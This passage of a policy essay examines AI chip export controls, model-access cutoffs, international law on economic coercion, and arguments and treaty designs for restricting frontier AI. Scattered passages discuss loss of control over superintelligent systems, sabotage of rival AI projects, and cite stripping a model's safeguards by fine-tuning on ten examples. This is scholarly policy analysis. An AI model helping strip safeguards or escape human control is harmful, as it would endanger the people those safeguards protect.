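Countries that use frontier models but don't build them are the most exposed to domination over AI. According to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, all fifty top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, come from the United States or China. They argue that the directive of June 2026 demonstrated a dependence that had until then been theoretical. The US government published no criteria for the directive and at first made no exceptions for allies, and customers usually had no contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. China could restrict future versions of its companies' models in the same way.

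Refusing to supply something is not always domination, though. A baker who may turn customers away has little power over them if there is another bakery next door. Suppose a foreign model is worth *b* points a year to a country, and its best alternative is worth *a*. A government that threatens to cut off the model can extract concessions worth up to *b* − *a*. If the model is worth 40 and the country has no alternative, it might concede as much as 40 points to keep access. If it could run a freely downloadable model worth 30, it would concede at most 10, even in years when nobody used the downloadable model.

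Countries have made concessions for access and spent money on alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for an enormous AI campus. Their main precedent for alternatives is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. In response, Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. The power to deny the signal caused much of that spending, whether or not anyone ever used it.

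Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, but many could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers for government and critical infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy a country already has, although the developer may not release the next version. More ambitious national projects often replace one dependence with another. About 70 per cent of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

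American developers also depend on foreign customers, since they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and lose money when Washington cuts those customers off. This gives foreign governments some protection, but not much, because the officials who decide on a cutoff don't bear the loss.

### What counts as an injury in international law

A state suffers a legal injury when another state breaches an obligation owed to it, even if nobody is worse off. In 1946 British warships swept mines from Albanian waters without permission. The International Court of Justice ruled in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, without requiring Albania to show that the minesweeping had harmed any Albanian. The court treated its declaration of the violation as sufficient redress.

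A state can also suffer a large loss without any legal injury. The leading authority on economic pressure is the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. It had also ended economic aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a full trade embargo on 1 May 1985.

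The International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns something each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. American support for the contras met both conditions. American economic measures did not breach the rule against intervention. Without a treaty or other legal obligation, the judges wrote, a state need not keep trading with another "longer than it sees fit".

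Nicaragua did have a 1956 treaty with the United States that promised freedom of commerce and navigation between them, and either country could end it with one year's notice. The United States gave notice on the day it imposed the embargo. The International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke the treaty, but it found that the cut in the sugar quota did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty had an exception for measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the judges insisted that a measure must really be necessary. They saw no evidence that Nicaragua had become a threat in May 1985, when its policies had been the same for four years.

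A country without a treaty right to chips would therefore struggle to show that an export control is an unlawful intervention, since even a total embargo was not. Its best argument would be about conditions attached to the chips. A demand that it limit cooperation with China, for example, concerns its foreign policy, which meets the first requirement for unlawful intervention. The country would still have to show coercion. The judges ruled only on the measures Nicaragua complained of, so they left open whether harsher economic pressure could count as coercion.

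Trade treaties give a country better grounds for a claim. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans, and China challenged the American chip controls there in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. WTO rules allow a member to take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security, which leaves governments more discretion than the Nicaraguan treaty did.

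These rules are a poor measure of how much people lose. If the United States had given Nicaragua a year's notice and then imposed the same embargo, Nicaraguan farmers would have lost the same export market a year later, but their government would have had no complaint under the treaty.

Many governments think the law should forbid more, or that it already does. In June 2025 the General Assembly voted by 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to hold an annual day against "unilateral coercive measures", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. Those voting against included the European Union's members, the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia, according to News On AIR's *UN General Assembly declares Dec 4 as international day* (2025). The United Nations' *Opening Remarks at International Day against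 Unilateral Coercive Measures* describes most member states as opposed to such measures and some as willing to allow them in specific circumstances.

The vote did not settle the law, because Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states and this one condemns measures contrary to international law without specifying which ones are. The Assembly has also recommended economic pressure itself, asking members in 1962 to boycott South African goods because of apartheid. A customary rule needs general practice that states accept as law, and such a rule against unilateral sanctions is hard to find while the governments that impose most of them reject it.

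### How sanctions on states reach people

Until recently, there was little good evidence on how many people sanctions kill. Sanctioned countries are often poor, badly governed or at war, so their death rates might be high even without sanctions. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* reviewed 185 sources and identified 31 core studies. Only one of those used quasi-experimental methods, which look for situations that resemble an experiment.

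Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, tried to separate these causes. Their study, published in The Lancet Global Health, covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. They compared death rates in seven age groups, allowing for income, war, democracy, girls' schooling and other differences between countries, and used four methods to test whether sanctions were the cause:

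- They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They checked whether death rates had already begun to rise before sanctions started, and found no significant rise.
- They tested whether past or current sanctions predicted death rates better than future sanctions did. Past and current sanctions did predict them, and future sanctions did not.
- They used countries' votes at the United Nations to predict who would face unilateral sanctions, since governments seldom act alone against countries that vote as they do.

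Sanctions raised the death rate of children under five by about 9 per cent and that of people aged 60 to 80 by a little over 2 per cent. Economic sanctions increased infant mortality by about 6 per cent in the first three years and by more than 10 per cent after six. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000). That is more than five times the number of battle-related deaths and close to some estimates of all deaths from war, including civilian deaths. Children under five made up about half of the deaths they attribute to sanctions since 1970.

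The sanctions probably killed people by cutting the government revenue that pays for public health and the export earnings that pay for imported food and medicine. Banks and suppliers may also avoid dealing with aid organisations for fear of breaking the rules. So a government can lose revenue and stay in power while children suffer the most.

The result should be read with some caution. Countries that vote against the United States may also have worse economic policies, which could cause deaths even without sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues allowed for trade and economic policy and still found an effect in most of their tests, but no such study can rule out every hidden cause. Many of the death rates are estimates from surveys and censuses. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that has long criticised US sanctions, funded the research, and Rodríguez is an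 expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. The data are public, so other researchers can check the work.

These figures shouldn't be applied to chip controls, because the researchers recorded only whether a country was under a given type of sanction, and their estimates can't be scaled down to a ban on one product. Chip controls also avoid most of the ways that sanctions cause harm. China can still sell its exports, buy medicine and pay its nurses without Nvidia's best chips. Weapons sanctions are a closer comparison because they also restrict a narrow class of goods, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that they caused a statistically significant rise in deaths in only two of the seven age groups. But a weak statistical result doesn't rule out an effect. If better chips would have helped doctors find more tumours, the loss would appear as a slower fall in death rates over many years,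 which a study like this one could easily miss.

### What the chip controls have cost Chinese developers

Most evidence on the chip controls comes from companies, officials and tests of AI models, and much of it is from people with a stake in the answer. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule limited both how fast a chip could calculate and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

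DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report of December 2024 describes how engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which partly made up for the slower connections. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The restriction used up engineering time and some of each chip's capacity, but DeepSeek still built a strong model. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

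In a more recent test, which Woodward and Rogoyski report, British and American government institutes compared how well Kimi K3 and closed models could attack software and computer networks. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover of a browser component, out of 41 known flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
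| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap is large but narrowing. The comparison makes the closed models look slightly better than they should, because the testers switched off safeguards that ordinary users would face. It also can't show how much of the gap is due to chips, because American developers had a head start and more money, and Chinese ones could rent restricted chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

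A rough calculation shows how long a shortage of chips alone might delay a developer. Improvements in algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If controls leave a developer with one *k*th of the computing power it would have had, better algorithms make up the difference in about 8 × log₂ *k* months. A developer with a quarter of the computing power would reach the same performance about 16 months late, and one with a tenth about 27 months late. This assumes that the developer keeps up with new algorithms, although finding them also takes computing power. Its rivals will also have improved further by the time it reaches that performance.

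### Chinese substitutes

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years. He called the US export controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Huang wanted to sell chips to China and Kessler was defending his own policy, but both could be right, because Huawei can win customers from Nvidia while China as a whole remains short of chips.

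The controls' role in this shift is disputed. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have tried to replace foreign chips anyway. But the controls, unlike the subsidies, gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the better product. Beijing later added its own restrictions. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. An evaluator can blame Washington for losses that began with that order only to the extent that Beijing gave it because of the American controls.

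Substitutes reduce both the harm a control does and its usefulness. A developer that can't buy an Nvidia chip loses the difference between that chip and the best one it can still get, and the same difference measures how far the control has set back Chinese AI. Officials therefore can't consistently claim that the controls hold China back a long way but do Chinese developers little harm. Nor can critics consistently claim that the controls have failed because Huawei has caught up, and also that Chinese developers are suffering badly. However good the substitutes are, China has still spent money on chip factories that it could have spent on something else.

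### Effects on other countries

The AI Diffusion Rule threatened most other countries, but the government never enforced it. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe, it would have divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could have got almost none, and everyone else would have faced caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Governments in the middle tier had objected and perhaps changed their plans, but the caps never prevented them from buying chips.

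Under American pressure, the Netherlands restricted exports by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But ASML's sales to China rose in 2023 and 2024, as Chinese factories stocked up on older machines they could still buy. China's controls probably hurt third countries more directly. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment, and most observers saw this as retaliation. The requirement covered every destination, so European and Japanese manufacturers had to apply for licences because of a dispute between two other governments.

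Other countries may also have gained. A hospital in Kenya can use an open-weight Chinese model without getting permission from Washington or paying an American developer. But it is unclear whether that benefit should count in favour of the chip controls, because nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have released their models so freely if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

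## When is it justified to restrict what others may do with AI?

A restriction may leave someone worse off, as the chip ban left the hospital 10 points short. Its defenders can still argue that nobody has a right to endanger other people, that the restriction is self-defence, that everyone gains if everyone accepts the same limit, or that the winners can compensate the losers. Each argument supports different restrictions, and some support much less restriction than governments have imposed.

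### Endangering people who have not agreed

A man who keeps a tiger in his flat loses something when the police take it away, but the police don't wrong him, because his neighbours never agreed to live next to a tiger. Similarly, a company that trains a model it may be unable to control endangers people who have never heard of it. If the company had no right to endanger them, a government that stops it takes away nothing the company was entitled to.

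Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations suggested a lower figure. Many AI researchers think the danger from AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything.

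But the argument from consent, taken literally, forbids too much. Everyone who drives puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians mostly gain from a society with cars, ambulances and delivery vans. Whether people gain from a world with frontier AI depends on how large the risk is and whether they share in the benefits.

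The argument is also weaker against users than against developers, because most uses of a model are harmless. Suppose a ban does 0.01 points of harm to each of a million foreign users, or 10,000 points in total, and twenty of those users are attackers who would each do 1,000 points of damage. If the ban stops all twenty, it prevents 20,000 points of damage, twice the harm it does. If more than half of them switch to another model and do the same damage, the ban does more harm than it prevents.

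Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions often move dangerous activity to places where nobody monitors it. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Limiting the release of model weights also doesn't stop people from removing a model's safeguards. Researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, would rather let developers distribute model weights widely, with safeguards built into the chips that run the models.

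This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not how often, and a ban that misses some smugglers can still slow down the rest. It also shows that a government has to establish how much danger a restriction removes, rather than how dangerous the technology is. If weaker models could do the same work as Fable 5, as Anthropic said, the June order prevented very little, even if the capability itself was dangerous.

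### Self-defence and responsibility

Moral philosophers usually hold that defensive harm must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would do, and proportionate to the harm it prevents. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), argues that it also matters who is harmed. In his view, a person who is morally responsible for a wrongful threat is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning that the harm does not wrong him, provided that it helps to avert the threat. His best-known example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver has done nothing blameworthy, but McMahan thinks he is liable because he chose an activity that he knew could endanger people.

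A developer that trains a model it may lose control of resembles this driver, except that it knows the danger is much greater. A nurse who uses the model to translate leaflets does not, but her subscription helps pay for the next model. Seth Lazar's "The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War" (2010) describes the resulting problem. If a tiny contribution to a threat is enough to make people liable, nearly everybody in a country at war is a legitimate target, but if liability requires a large contribution, many soldiers are not legitimate targets either. The same dilemma arises for an AI company's customers and junior engineers.

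McMahan allows harming people who are not liable, as the lesser evil, but only to prevent a much greater harm. Losing access to a model is also far less harmful than being shot, so officials need less justification for restricting access. But they still have to count the losses of people who pose no threat, and give those losses more weight than the losses of people who do.

By these standards the June order was poorly targeted. The people Lutnick feared worked for a few intelligence services, but the order cut off hundreds of millions of others. It is harder to say whether the order was necessary. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique, so a much narrower measure was available. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem beforehand. If he is right, the order may have prompted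 the filter.

The November chip rule is better targeted, because it mainly covers data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in embargoed countries. But the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to what it does. The rule also makes it harder for a Shanghai firm that designs cancer drugs to rent chips, even though that firm is not responsible for the Chinese army's plans.

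### When both sides gain from a limit

A government can also justify a limit on AI by showing that it benefits the parties it restricts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause until it is safe. In the model, a pause is temporary, and one of the states still reaches superintelligence eventually.

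The winner's payoff is 1 if its system is safe. The loser's is then 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the system is unsafe, both states lose *C*. A state that paused builds a safe system for certain, while one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning, *s* the chance that its own system is safe, and *t* the chance that its rival's is. The state's expected payoff is

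*P* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*].

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, so *W* = 1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent when the states are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence. If a catastrophe would cost as much as winning is worth, so that *C* = 1, the formula gives these payoffs, with state A's first:

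| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so without a treaty both race and each gets a payoff of 0.28. A binding limit raises each state's payoff to 0.50. Each loses the option of racing but gains more from the other state losing it too.

The states need less from a treaty as *C* rises. Racing against a paused rival yields 0.695 − 0.1226*C*, which is less than the 0.50 from a joint pause once *C* exceeds about 1.59. Above that, each state wants to pause as long as the other does, so they only need a treaty to assure them that the other will pause. Above about 8.86, each prefers to pause even if its rival races, so they don't need a treaty.

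When two states are unequal, a binding limit can leave one of them worse off. Suppose one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *C* = 2. The leader then does best by pausing, while the laggard does best by racing to catch up.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty: only the laggard races | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Treaty: both pause | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The treaty raises the total from 0.75 to 1.00, but the laggard loses 0.08. Each state is better off only if the leader gives the laggard something in return, which the leader can do because it gains 0.33.

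In this model, a joint pause beats a joint race however small *C* is. This is partly because Roussel and colleagues assume that a joint pause removes the danger, leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged, and involves no loss from delay. If the delay instead lowers each state's payoff by *D*, then for equal states with *W* = 1, the joint pause is better only if *D* is less than 0.15 × (0.5 + *C*), or 0.225 when *C* = 1. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that waiting does great harm to people alive now could reject the pause for that reason.

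The model also has only two states, which choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and expect that more competitors would make a stable pause less likely. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Countries outside the race don't appear in the model, although a catastrophe would kill their people too. Those people would be safer during a pause but would wait longer for new medicines.

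Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and no state could be sure that its rival had stopped. The first table shows how much trust a state needs. Suppose a rival that has promised to pause secretly races with probability *q*. A state that keeps its own promise expects 0.50 × (1 − *q*) + 0.06 × *q*, which is more than the 0.28 from an open race as long as *q* is below about one half. So honest states can gain from a treaty even if inspections are imperfect, though inspections must also deter each state from cheating.

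### Compensating the people who lose

Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea of compensation to risk. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds superintelligence, she shares the danger, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if it goes well.

Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a *Risk Compensation Principle*. Policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the people an activity endangers, even if it never injures them. This matters most when compensation after an injury would be impossible, for example because the victim would be dead or the company bankrupt. They add that the principle shouldn't discourage useful experiments. If an inventor has to pay for every risk he creates but earns nothing from the benefits he gives strangers, he may stop inventing.

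The same reasoning can apply to people who lose access to AI. Suppose the United States lets its companies keep building more powerful models but forbids them to sell to Azerbaijan. The girl still bears the risk of an American accident, but she no longer gets the AI tutor or diagnosis that might have made up for it, so the principle gives her a stronger claim than before. A worldwide pause is different because it removes the danger along with the product.

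The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more direct argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considered a society that forbids people with epilepsy to drive. Most of them would never have hit anyone, and the ban deprives them of something other people take for granted. Nozick thought that those who gain safety from such a ban must compensate the people it disadvantages, perhaps by paying for taxis. He didn't think they owed compensation to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, because that isn't an ordinary or important part of life.

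The hospital that lost access to chips is like the driver with epilepsy. It wanted to do something ordinary and useful, and the government stopped it because other buyers might be dangerous. An intelligence service that wanted the chips for break-ins is more like the roulette player. A government that accepts Nozick's argument should therefore compensate the hospital, for example with a supervised service for reading scans. It could reasonably ask the hospital to accept inspections in return.

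Paying people to give something up can encourage threats. If a state receives money for not building a dangerous model, other states may announce plans to build one. A government can reduce this problem by compensating people only for benefits they would have had, and by providing those benefits directly instead of paying money. For example, it could offer a supervised scan service, which would be very useful to a hospital but of little use to a government that was bluffing about its plans.

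Compensation might become cheap if superintelligence works. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, once the world economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would give everyone $40,000 a year. But this only gives people who lose access now a reason to expect generosity later. A country that much more powerful than the rest could also break its promise to compensate them, and the girl in Azerbaijan would have no way to enforce it.

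### Four arrangements between states

Fairness between states depends on who makes the rules as well as who gains from them. The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The AI Diffusion Rule, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would each distribute burdens and power differently.

| Arrangement | Who is constrained | Who decides | What the constrained receive |
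|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly states without nuclear weapons | Each state chooses whether to join; every recognised nuclear power can block changes | Civil nuclear technology, their neighbours' restraint and a promise of disarmament talks |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Most countries outside a small group of US allies | The US government | A quota of chips, and more if they sign an agreement |
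| Draft superintelligence agreement | Every member, including the United States and China; non-members get no AI chips | The United States and China, each with a veto | Less danger, existing AI and some approved new uses |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any state whose AI project alarms a powerful rival | Each rival able to disable the project | Nothing guaranteed, though their rivals face the same threat |

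### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them. All other members promise not to acquire any, and they must let international inspectors check all their civil nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to share equipment and knowledge. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

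The cut-off date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't name any country, so the rule is universal in form. But universalizability requires that the nuclear powers would have accepted a date that put them on the other side, and it is hard to believe they would have. They can also veto any amendment. On the other hand, states joined by choice and may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Most of them also gained a good deal, because a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either.

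According to a history in the magazine Asterisk, the treaty helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, as did export controls, the threat of sanctions and force, a growing norm against the weapons, and the superpowers' promises to protect allies that did not acquire their own. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

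The nuclear powers kept their own side of the bargain less well. The disarmament promise had no deadline, and when the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other. The members' review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on stating in the draft that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Many states were also concerned that the inspectors' governing board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. If accepting inspections doesn't protect a country from attack, other countries have less reason to accept them.

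The same bargain would be harder to strike over AI. The treaty offered most countries civil technology in return for giving up a weapon they had already decided not to build. Chip controls often withhold the civil technology itself. Asterisk also points out that safety researchers worry about civilian AI systems as much as military ones, so a government can't simply ban the weapons and share everything else.

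### Quotas under the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule gave its middle group of countries much less say. A company in one of these countries could have received about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). Each country could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Trusted cloud companies could have built more, but could have put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

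Giving each country the same quota allows small countries more chips per person. Iceland and India were both in the middle group, so the quota would have allowed Iceland about one chip for every eight people and India about one for every 29,000. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought India would soon reach its limit and should get more. They also report that India and Israel complained about being excluded from the favoured group.

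The rule's groups didn't closely match the risk of chips reaching China. That risk would be a reasonable ground for treating countries differently, and the rule's defenders could say it was greater in the middle group. But Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in that group even though Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered their smuggling risk low. The rule also had no stated procedure for moving up to the favoured group, so a country that tightened its customs checks could not be sure of better treatment.

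The US government also wanted to use chips as leverage to get other countries to adopt American technology standards and security protections. Security conditions can be part of a legitimate defence. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the next administration might also be tempted to demand lower tariffs or higher military spending. A government that would lift a restriction in return for lower tariffs can't claim to need the restriction for its safety, and its power to set such terms is a form of domination.

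### A draft treaty led by two powers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft sets limits by the number of calculations used to train a model. Members could train small models freely. Above 10²² calculations, a developer would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving cars. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using them but not retrain them extensively.

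Unlike the nuclear treaty, the draft does not let a privileged class of states keep the dangerous technology. The United States would give up its lead, and China would give up trying to overtake it. The moratorium model supports this kind of limit, which avoids the injustice of leaving the girl in Azerbaijan with the risk and no benefit.

Its rules for making decisions are less equal. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and either could veto its decisions, though they could admit other countries later. The council would have to approve any inspection of a suspicious site unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, while Brazil could not. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power lies, and they expect each country to watch the other with its own intelligence services anyway. This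 may well be the only treaty the United States and China would sign, but that doesn't justify denying Brazil a vote on which medical models count as exceptions.

Countries outside the agreement would fare worst. Members would deny them AI chips and could impose sanctions or disrupt their projects, so joining would be much less voluntary than it was with the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, no country is entitled to stay out and build one. A country that wanted chips only for its hospitals could still object to having to accept rules made by two other governments to get them.

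The draft also restricts people inside the member states. It would ban some AI research, with penalties, and let officials interview researchers and track where they worked. The International Science and Technology Center, a precedent Scher and colleagues mention, shows how to compensate such people. Founded in 1994, it kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their skills.

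### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that powerful states will restrain one another without a treaty. If one state seems close to superintelligence, its rivals will fear that it will dominate them or lose control of its system, and they will disable the project. They might start with spying, then move to secret tampering and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the threat of sabotage already exists and could postpone superintelligence.

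Sabotage fits McMahan's account better than an export control in one respect, because it targets the project that creates the danger, while an export control can also harm a hospital that wanted to buy the same chips. To keep the damage proportionate, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, preferring cyberattacks to bombs, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

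The weakness is that each rival judges for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect an attack if any rival *believes* its project poses an unacceptable risk. For McMahan, liability depends on whether the threat is real, so a government that sabotages a harmless project by mistake wrongs its owners, even if the mistake was reasonable. Secret sabotage makes mistakes harder to correct, because the victim may not know about the attack and so can't offer evidence in its defence.

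A state that leads in AI can lower the risk of attack by reassuring its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States commit to never using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They admit that such a promise is hard to believe, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous and a later president may have different aims. But they think it could still help, because rivals would probably be unsure whether the United States could dominate them at all, and a little reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

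Patell and Guest recommend this restraint because it would serve American interests, not as a concession to rivals. It therefore offers little to countries that couldn't disable an American data centre. China can demand reassurance because it could attack. Kenya and Azerbaijan would bear the same risk from a failed American project but have nothing to bargain with.
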